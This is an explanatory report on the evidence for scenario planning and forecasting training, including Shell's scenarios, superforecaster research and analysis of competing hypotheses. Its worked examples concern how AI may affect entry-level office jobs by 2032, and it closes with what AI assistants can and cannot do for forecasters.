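Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable than others. Phadnis and colleagues note that success may have led to the planning, because successful companies have more money and time to spend on it.

Much of the remaining evidence consists of stories about particular firms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives the example of the delivery company UPS, whose managers considered a scenario called "Brave New World", set in a deregulated global market. It reportedly convinced them to invest in retail locations. This is a specific decision, but nobody knows what UPS would have done without the scenario. Schoemaker, one of the method's leading promoters, called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal" in 2004.

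Reviews of the research have also been critical. Frith and Tapinos (2020) argue in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most authors assert that scenario planning works but rarely have a rigorous way to show which of its features lead to which results. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, consider the field useful in practice but weak in theory and method. In 2023, Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette published a review of reviews in the journal *Futures*, covering the types of scenario planning and their effectiveness. Such a review can organise the literature but can't make up for the lack of control groups in the original studies.

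Governments also have trouble getting anyone to act on a scenario. A European Environment Agency report that drew on 52 pieces of research concludes that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy. They may contain information that officials don't need, or lack the support of influential people. Sometimes the organisation has no regular process for using them.

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the UK's 2023 AI scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. Neither statement identifies a policy that officials changed as a result. Health department officials did adapt the scenarios to their own field and check them with clinicians, as described earlier. To show influence, a department could publish what it planned before and after the exercise, and why. This would take little effort, and it would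 also be useful if it showed that a stress test had confirmed the original plan.

### How good is the evidence from Shell?

Almost every account of scenario planning mentions that Shell had imagined an oil crisis before the 1973 embargo. Shell says that its scenarios have helped generations of leaders make better decisions. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) draws on fifty years of personal experience with Shell and other organisations to argue that scenarios can help to show opportunities, challenges and barriers. Participants know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a stake in the method's reputation.

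*‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) draws on the papers of Pierre Wack, who led much of Shell's scenario work. In June 1971 Wack presented three scenarios to Shell's executives, one of which was a crisis, but the presentation prompted little action. He and his colleagues then went to a monastery in France to work out how to be more persuasive. In September 1972 he gave a more dramatic presentation, with a supply gap expected around an OPEC meeting planned for 1975, but the embargo came in 1973.

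Shell's leaders did respond, partly by deciding to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. But other oil companies gave similar warnings, so Shell was not unusual in foreseeing trouble. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected how Shell ran its business, and argues that Wack and his associates built up much of his reputation afterwards. Turnbull accepts much of this criticism but thinks Wack's papers show that his forecasts did influence the company.

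Scenarios can also influence decisions by persuading people, without improving their judgement. Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell used its scenarios strategically to answer claims from oil producers and environmental thinkers that oil was a limited resource. Turnbull similarly argues that Shell used the crisis scenario to steer the British government towards energy saving and away from interfering with the company. Scenarios published by an AI company could also serve to persuade, since leaving out a tighter form of regulation may make it seem unthinkable.

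Supporters often say that scenarios were never meant to predict (for Shell's, see Harvard Business Review, 2013). That is a reasonable defence when a scenario doesn't come true, but anyone who uses it can't also cite the embargo Shell foresaw as proof that the method works. They would need to point to a decision, such as an investment that Shell made or cancelled because of the scenarios and that its competitors got wrong. The claim that scenario planning made Shell more successful still rests mainly on the accounts of people who practised or promoted it.

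### Would scenarios written by AI be any better?

AI can produce scenarios quickly enough for an organisation to repeat the exercise whenever conditions change, which is rarely practical with a workshop. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that stories written by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent, and that invented facts make them less credible. Their program, Polyscene, avoids some of these problems because an analyst defines the events it can use. Testing whether its stories improve decisions would require an experiment with people.

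Tetlock's result suggests that reading scenarios can inflate people's probability estimates, and better writing would make this worse. A workshop might produce four vivid scenarios of mass unemployment in a day, while a language model can produce forty in a few minutes, each with names, dates and a convincing cause. If each scenario added one percentage point to a reader's estimate, all forty would add an absurd 40 points. A fair experiment would randomly assign officials to read AI-written scenarios, human-written scenarios or a plain list of facts, then compare their probability estimates and their choices.

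### What order should the work go in?

If stories distort probabilities but help people to think of better plans, it makes sense to keep the two jobs apart. The city council could proceed like this:

1. Before reading any scenario, each councillor privately gives probabilities for a few broad outcomes that don't overlap and together cover every possibility.
2. The group works through several contrasting scenarios, including at least one in which little changes. It looks for new options and for ways in which each plan could fail, and leaves the probabilities alone.
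3. Each councillor may then revise the probabilities, but has to write down the new fact that justifies each change. Somebody checks that the totals are still 100 per cent.
4. The council compares its plans, using both sets of probabilities to see whether the choice depends on them.

The third step distinguishes what participants learned from the effect of a vivid story. A councillor who learns in the workshop that one insurer employs a third of the city's office workers has a good reason to raise her estimate of job losses from 30 to 42 per cent. If she raised it only because she pictured the insurer's empty offices so clearly, she should go back to 30.

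Sometimes people in a workshop think of an outcome that nobody had listed, such as office jobs surviving but pay collapsing. Suppose a councillor had given a 70 per cent chance to "no large fall in jobs" and now thinks this new outcome has a 15 per cent chance. It was already part of the 70 per cent, so she should split that figure into 15 and 55 and leave the 30 per cent for large job losses unchanged. If she added the 15 per cent on top, her probabilities would total 115 per cent, the same kind of mistake Tetlock's experts made.

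Starting with numbers also has a drawback, because people may cling to their first estimates and treat the scenarios as entertainment. Keeping the first answers private should help, since nobody has to defend them in front of colleagues. None of the experiments described here compared this order with any other, so the evidence for it is indirect. An organisation that runs many workshops could test it fairly easily by having half of its groups give probabilities first and the other half read the scenarios first, then scoring the forecasts that come due within a year or two.

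## Which analytic skills does this reasoning need, and can they be taught?

Reasoning about an intermediate future takes at least seven skills, and people can learn some of them in under an hour. In a large tournament, trained forecasters did 6 to 12 per cent better than untrained ones on questions that were mostly open for a few months. Nobody has shown that the same training helps with questions about AI that take a decade to answer.

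The skills are:

1. splitting a question into parts;
2. choosing historical comparisons and seeing where they fail;
3. tracing causes through adoption, prices, law and politics;
4. reasoning conditionally;
5. keeping likely, plausible and desirable outcomes apart;
6. judging mixed outcomes by who gains and who loses;
7. deciding in advance what evidence would change one's mind.

An analyst would need all seven skills to work out what will happen to entry-level office work in the United States by 2032. Figures in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

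### Splitting the question and finding comparisons

"What will happen" is too vague to forecast, so the analyst could ask whether people aged 22 to 27 will hold at least 20 per cent fewer office jobs in December 2032 than in December 2026. The answer depends on how much office work customers want, how many hours of human labour each piece of work takes, and what share of those hours junior staff work. Suppose demand grows by 20 per cent, AI cuts the human hours per piece by 30 per cent, and the junior share of the remaining hours falls from 20 per cent to 16 per cent. Junior jobs then fall by about a third (1.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.67). If demand grows by 60 per cent instead, they fall by only 10 per cent. It is therefore worth spending a good part of the research time on demand growth.

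Researchers also disagree about the starting point. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Kinder, who has studied the same question with the Yale Budget Lab, finds the overall labour market still mostly intact. Both findings can be right, because if those young workers make up 2 per cent of the workforce, a 13 per cent fall among them lowers total employment by only about a quarter of one per cent, which is easy to miss in national figures.

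A 20 per cent fall by 2032 would be about as fast as the decline in American manufacturing jobs in the sector's worst decade. Factories employed about 17.3 million people in 2000 and 11.5 million in 2010, a pace that would remove 22 per cent of jobs in six years. The decline was slower over the longer period that Kinder describes, when factories lost roughly 8 million jobs in three decades from a peak of about 19.5 million, or 10 per cent every six years.

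But anyone who starts from manufacturing has already chosen a sector that declined. Kinder discusses a chart of the past 150 years in which office and administrative support work rises and then falls, while professional and managerial work climbs steadily. A junior paralegal is partly a clerk and partly a trainee professional, so both trends apply, even though they point in opposite directions. The factory comparison also fails because factories closed in particular towns and dismissed established workers, whereas law firms everywhere can shrink their junior staff by hiring fewer graduates.

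Even a rough comparison can expose overconfidence. Chang and colleagues cite the American claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4 per cent of the world's countries had nuclear weapons, 13 per cent had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and 17 per cent of Middle Eastern countries did. Analysts had specific evidence about Iraq that could have justified a much higher probability, but they left no record of considering any of these percentages as a starting point.

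### From a new tool to a smaller graduate intake

Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 on each contract it reviews, $600 of it on junior staff, and AI halves the junior hours. The cost falls to $700. If the firm passes the whole saving on to clients, junior work holds steady only if the 30 per cent price cut doubles the number of contracts. If the firm keeps its price the same, clients have no new reason to order more contract reviews, so junior work halves and the partners keep the extra $300 per contract. Kinder considers something like the second result plausible, with about as many partners as before, much higher profits for each, and far fewer juniors. She accepts that cheaper legal work could expand the market enough to preserve the jobs, as has happened in some industries, but regards this as one possibility among several.

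Law and politics come next in the chain. An insurer might require a named person to check every contract, but this would probably protect an experienced lawyer's hours rather than a junior's. Politicians might subsidise graduate jobs, but only once they notice the problem. A firm that employs 300 juniors for three years each normally hires 100 a year. If it cuts that to 50, it will have 150 juniors after three years without having dismissed anyone. Redundancy figures would not include the lost jobs, and most of the graduates it didn't hire would have too little work history to claim unemployment insurance.

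Conditional reasoning links this chain to the speed of AI progress. The analyst might put the chance of a 20 per cent fall in junior office jobs at 10, 30 and 60 per cent under slow, moderate and rapid progress. Weighting these estimates by the surveyed economists' probabilities for the three scenarios (39, 47 and 14 per cent) gives an overall chance of 26 per cent.

People easily confuse the chance of a large fall if progress is rapid with the chance that progress was rapid if a large fall occurs. In this example, rapid progress makes a large fall likely, but moderate progress is the more likely explanation for one, because it contributes 14 of the 26 points and rapid progress contributes 8. If junior jobs did collapse, the chance that AI had advanced rapidly would be just under a third, so a newspaper that treated the collapse as proof of superhuman AI would probably be wrong.

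### Judging the result and deciding what would change the forecast

The analyst may think a fall of more than half is plausible but give it only a 4 per cent chance. Whether the fall is desirable is a separate question, but people's wishes can influence their estimates. The analyst can check for this by imagining that they want the opposite result. If a trade union economist would lower her estimate of job losses after moving to a company that sells AI agents, without any new evidence, her estimate partly reflects who employs her.

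More junior jobs would not be better for everyone, so the analyst should list the groups affected.

| Group | Possible change by 2032 | Would unemployment figures show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm partners | Higher profits | No |
| Clients | Cheaper contracts, if firms pass on the savings | No |
| Graduates whom firms no longer hire | Lower pay and no route to becoming a partner | Not if they find other work |
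| Plumbers and electricians | More competition from people avoiding office careers | Only if some lose their work |
| People who rely on public services | Less money, if high earners pay less tax | No |

The last two rows draw on Kinder's arguments that wages in the skilled trades would collapse if enough displaced professionals and ambitious 18-year-olds managed to enter them, and that high earners pay a disproportionate share of taxes. The table doesn't settle how to weigh the groups. A tenant's gain from being able to afford a lawyer for the first time may matter more than a law partner's extra profit, and the analyst has to state that judgement openly instead of hiding it in a total.

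Finally, the analyst should decide now how much future evidence would count. Suppose she expects a 15 per cent drop in graduate hiring by 2028 with a probability of 70 per cent if the large fall is on its way, and 20 per cent if it isn't. Starting from 26 per cent, seeing the drop should raise her forecast to

(0.26 × 0.7) / (0.26 × 0.7 + 0.74 × 0.2) = 55 per cent.

If the drop doesn't come, her forecast should fall to 12 per cent. Writing down both numbers in 2026 makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result in 2028. It also shows her which signposts are worth watching, since evidence she considers equally likely in both cases would leave the forecast at 26 per cent.

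### Can an hour of training help?

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose scenario course was described earlier. After the tournament's first year, the project combined that course with its probability training and taught the result for three more years. Chang and colleagues report that trained forecasters did 12, 6 and 7 per cent better than untrained ones in those years. Because forecasters were randomly assigned to training, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between people who chose to take a course and people who didn't. In the third year, however, returning forecasters did 9 per cent better with training, while newcomers did only 3 per cent better, which could be due to chance.

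The later version of the course taught ten principles. Six concerned probability and method:

- start from comparable cases;
- hunt for the right information;
- adjust the forecast when news arrives;
- use mathematical models where they exist;
- examine past mistakes;
- choose where to spend effort.

The other four concerned politics, such as knowing what powerful people want and how institutions usually behave.

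In the final year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Those who ticked comparable cases had the best scores, averaging 0.17 on a scale adjusted for difficulty, where lower is better. Those who ticked nothing averaged 0.37. The political principles had no clear link with accuracy. These results are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because people may have looked for comparable cases mainly when good ones were easy to find. Chang and colleagues had built the course to win a tournament and did not test the principles one at a time.

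The course covers some of the seven skills well, especially comparisons and updating. It barely covers how to judge mixed outcomes, which a tournament could not have scored anyway. A forecaster can correctly predict that 30 per cent of junior jobs will disappear without having anything useful to say about what the country owes the people who would have filled them.

### What do accurate forecasters do differently?

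Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who forecast in both of the tournament's first two years. Accuracy was partly a stable skill. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, and the best group remained much more accurate than the worst for the rest of the two years. The table shows how strongly several traits, habits and conditions correlated with accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

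| Trait, habit or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasting repeatedly on the same question | 0.49 |
| Taking longer before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Scoring well on intelligence tests | 0.22 |
| Knowing more about politics | 0.22 |
| Having had probability training | 0.17 |
| Weighing evidence against one's own view fairly | 0.10 |

Updating and time spent accounted for about 29 per cent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, while intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10 per cent. An organisation choosing analysts would therefore learn more from watching them forecast for a few months than from giving them tests. The correlation between intelligence and accuracy also fell with practice, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

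The figure for repeated forecasting needs careful interpretation, because someone who revises a forecast a week before the deadline knows more than someone who answered once at the start. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, though the other relationships remained strong. So updating seems to help because it uses later news. An analyst who delivers a report on 2032 and never updates it gets none of this benefit.

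These were also unusual people. All had degrees, 83 per cent were men, and they scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a test of resisting answers that seem obvious but are wrong. Differences in intelligence may look less important in such an able group than they would among the public. Mellers (2015) concludes in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Training and good working conditions help, but they don't turn everyone into a superforecaster.

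### Do the techniques that intelligence agencies teach work?

Intelligence agencies teach "structured analytic techniques", procedures meant to make analysts think more carefully. In 2004, Congress required American agencies to use them, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistake about Iraq's weapons. According to the National Academies, the techniques are also meant to improve teamwork and to document the reasoning behind a judgement.

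The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, and rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the explanations apart.
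5. Add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items.
7. Report the conclusion, including how likely the alternatives are.
8. List future signs that would support or undermine it.

Suppose graduate hiring has dropped by 2028 and an analyst wants to know why.

| Evidence | AI does the work | Recession | Work moved abroad |
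|---|---|---|---|
| The drop is largest in tasks AI does well | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Managers report giving junior tasks to AI | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Firms are still hiring senior staff | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Some firms cut hiring before they bought AI | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Negative ratings only** | **−1** | **−2** | **0** |
| **All ratings** | **+4** | **−1** | **0** |

ACH puts "work moved abroad" first because nothing in the table contradicts it, even though nothing supports it either. Adding up all the ratings puts AI first. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, criticise ACH's rule for ignoring supporting evidence. One awkward fact rarely disproves an explanation of a particular event, whereas a single black swan does disprove the claim that all swans are white. ACH also has no step for asking how common each explanation is to begin with.

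Heuer's own chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), calls the method "surprisingly effective" and proven. Tests have not supported that claim. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use ACH after half a day's training or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. Nine of the 25 ACH users chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only three of the ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 in the other group.

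Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the same experiment, using the probabilities that the 50 analysts gave. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but they averaged 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH users were much better at judging which facts were useful, but this didn't make their answers more accurate. Simple arithmetic afterwards improved accuracy more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to total 100 per cent cut the average error by 35 per cent, and also averaging the analysts' answers brought the reduction to 61 per cent.

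Defenders of ACH can point out that the invented task was nothing like real intelligence work, where evidence is ambiguous and nobody supplies exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That isn't certain, because ACH is meant to stop people clinging to a favourite explanation, and few analysts would start with one in a task about invented tribes. Perhaps more importantly, only five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only negative evidence, and many in the other group drew similar tables without being told to. The experiment therefore tested the training as analysts use it, and it may understate the value of a table.

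Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used more realistic conditions, giving 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability. Again, ACH did not make people's probabilities more consistent with one another. An agency could reasonably drop the scoring rule and keep the table and the list of future signs, which make reasoning easier for colleagues to check.

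### How far does this evidence reach?

The tournament questions that Mellers and colleagues studied stayed open for an average of 109 days and a maximum of 418. The question about junior office jobs runs for six years, about twenty times the average. A question about 2040 or 2050 is even further from what the training experiments covered.

Some of what the courses teach applies to a forecast for any date, such as checking that probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Comparable cases are still useful but harder to find, because few past technologies could do so much of an office's work. Fine calibration is the least likely to carry over. Mellers and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that skill develops only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people have chances to practise. An analyst working on the 2032 question will see only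 one result, whereas the tournament's forecasters each answered an average of 121 questions in two years.

The closest evidence on longer horizons is discouraging. In 1988 Tetlock asked professionals about events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence, and they often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. They had no special training in forecasting, so the result doesn't show that training would have failed. But the CIA's *Limits of Prediction* argues that some errors come from limits that nobody can overcome, such as sudden breaks in a trend. Better training would not have enabled anyone in 2020 to predict when ChatGPT would appear.

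An analyst can get some feedback sooner by forecasting intermediate steps. She could predict graduate hiring, the price of a standard contract review and the share of law firms using AI agents for each year from 2027 to 2031, then revise her view of 2032 after each result. That would give her 15 results to update on before the deadline, and repeated updating is the habit most closely linked with accuracy. The results would be correlated, and predicting them well wouldn't prove that she could foresee a change in the law in 2031. Still, she could find out that she had misunderstood the legal market without waiting six years.

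### What do AI assistants leave for people to do?

AI assistants can already do much of the routine work. They can break a question into parts, propose twenty historical comparisons, calculate how new evidence changes a probability, and check the news every day for the signs an analyst has chosen. They can also forecast events a few months ahead about as well as professionals. Less research has tested whether people forecast better with AI help.

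Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2025). Some could consult an AI assistant told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had one told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent, although the results depended noticeably on one unusual question.

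Oddly, deliberately bad advice helped almost as much as good advice. The overconfident assistant may still have supplied useful facts, or discussing a question with any strong model may make people think harder about it. The assistants ran on a model that is now long out of date. Current ones would probably give better advice, but a person who overrules a very good forecaster may make the forecast worse.

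Suppose an AI system's estimate of job losses is typically off by 10 percentage points and an analyst's by 20, and their errors are independent. A simple average of the two is off by about 11 points, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the analyst's estimate a weight of one-fifth reduces the error to about 9 points. So a weaker forecaster can still improve the result, provided that she knows something the system doesn't and gives her own estimate a small enough weight. For example, the recruitment director of a large law firm may know that the firm plans to halve its graduate intake next year, which no public source reports.

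The analyst also has to check the assistant's comparisons. An assistant might answer the question about junior jobs with a fluent account of how typists found new work in the 1980s. The analyst then has to check whether the figures are real and whether typists are comparable to trainee lawyers. This takes more knowledge than accepting the answer, and a confident explanation can make the check seem unnecessary. As a precaution, the analyst can write down her own forecast first, then ask the assistant for the best case against it.

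Choosing the question and judging the result are harder to delegate to an assistant. It can list who gains and who loses from cheaper legal work and describe several ways to weigh those gains and losses. But citizens and their representatives still have to decide how much a graduate's lost career counts against a tenant's access to a lawyer, and they may reject an answer that no accountable person will defend.

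The running question also applies to forecasting teams, because collecting comparisons and updating spreadsheets is entry-level office work. If AI does all of it, a team may stop hiring juniors and in ten years have nobody who has learned from being wrong. The team could avoid this by having trainees make and score their own forecasts before they see the assistant's. This would take a little time, but it would give trainees the practice and feedback that the tournament's forecasters learned from.
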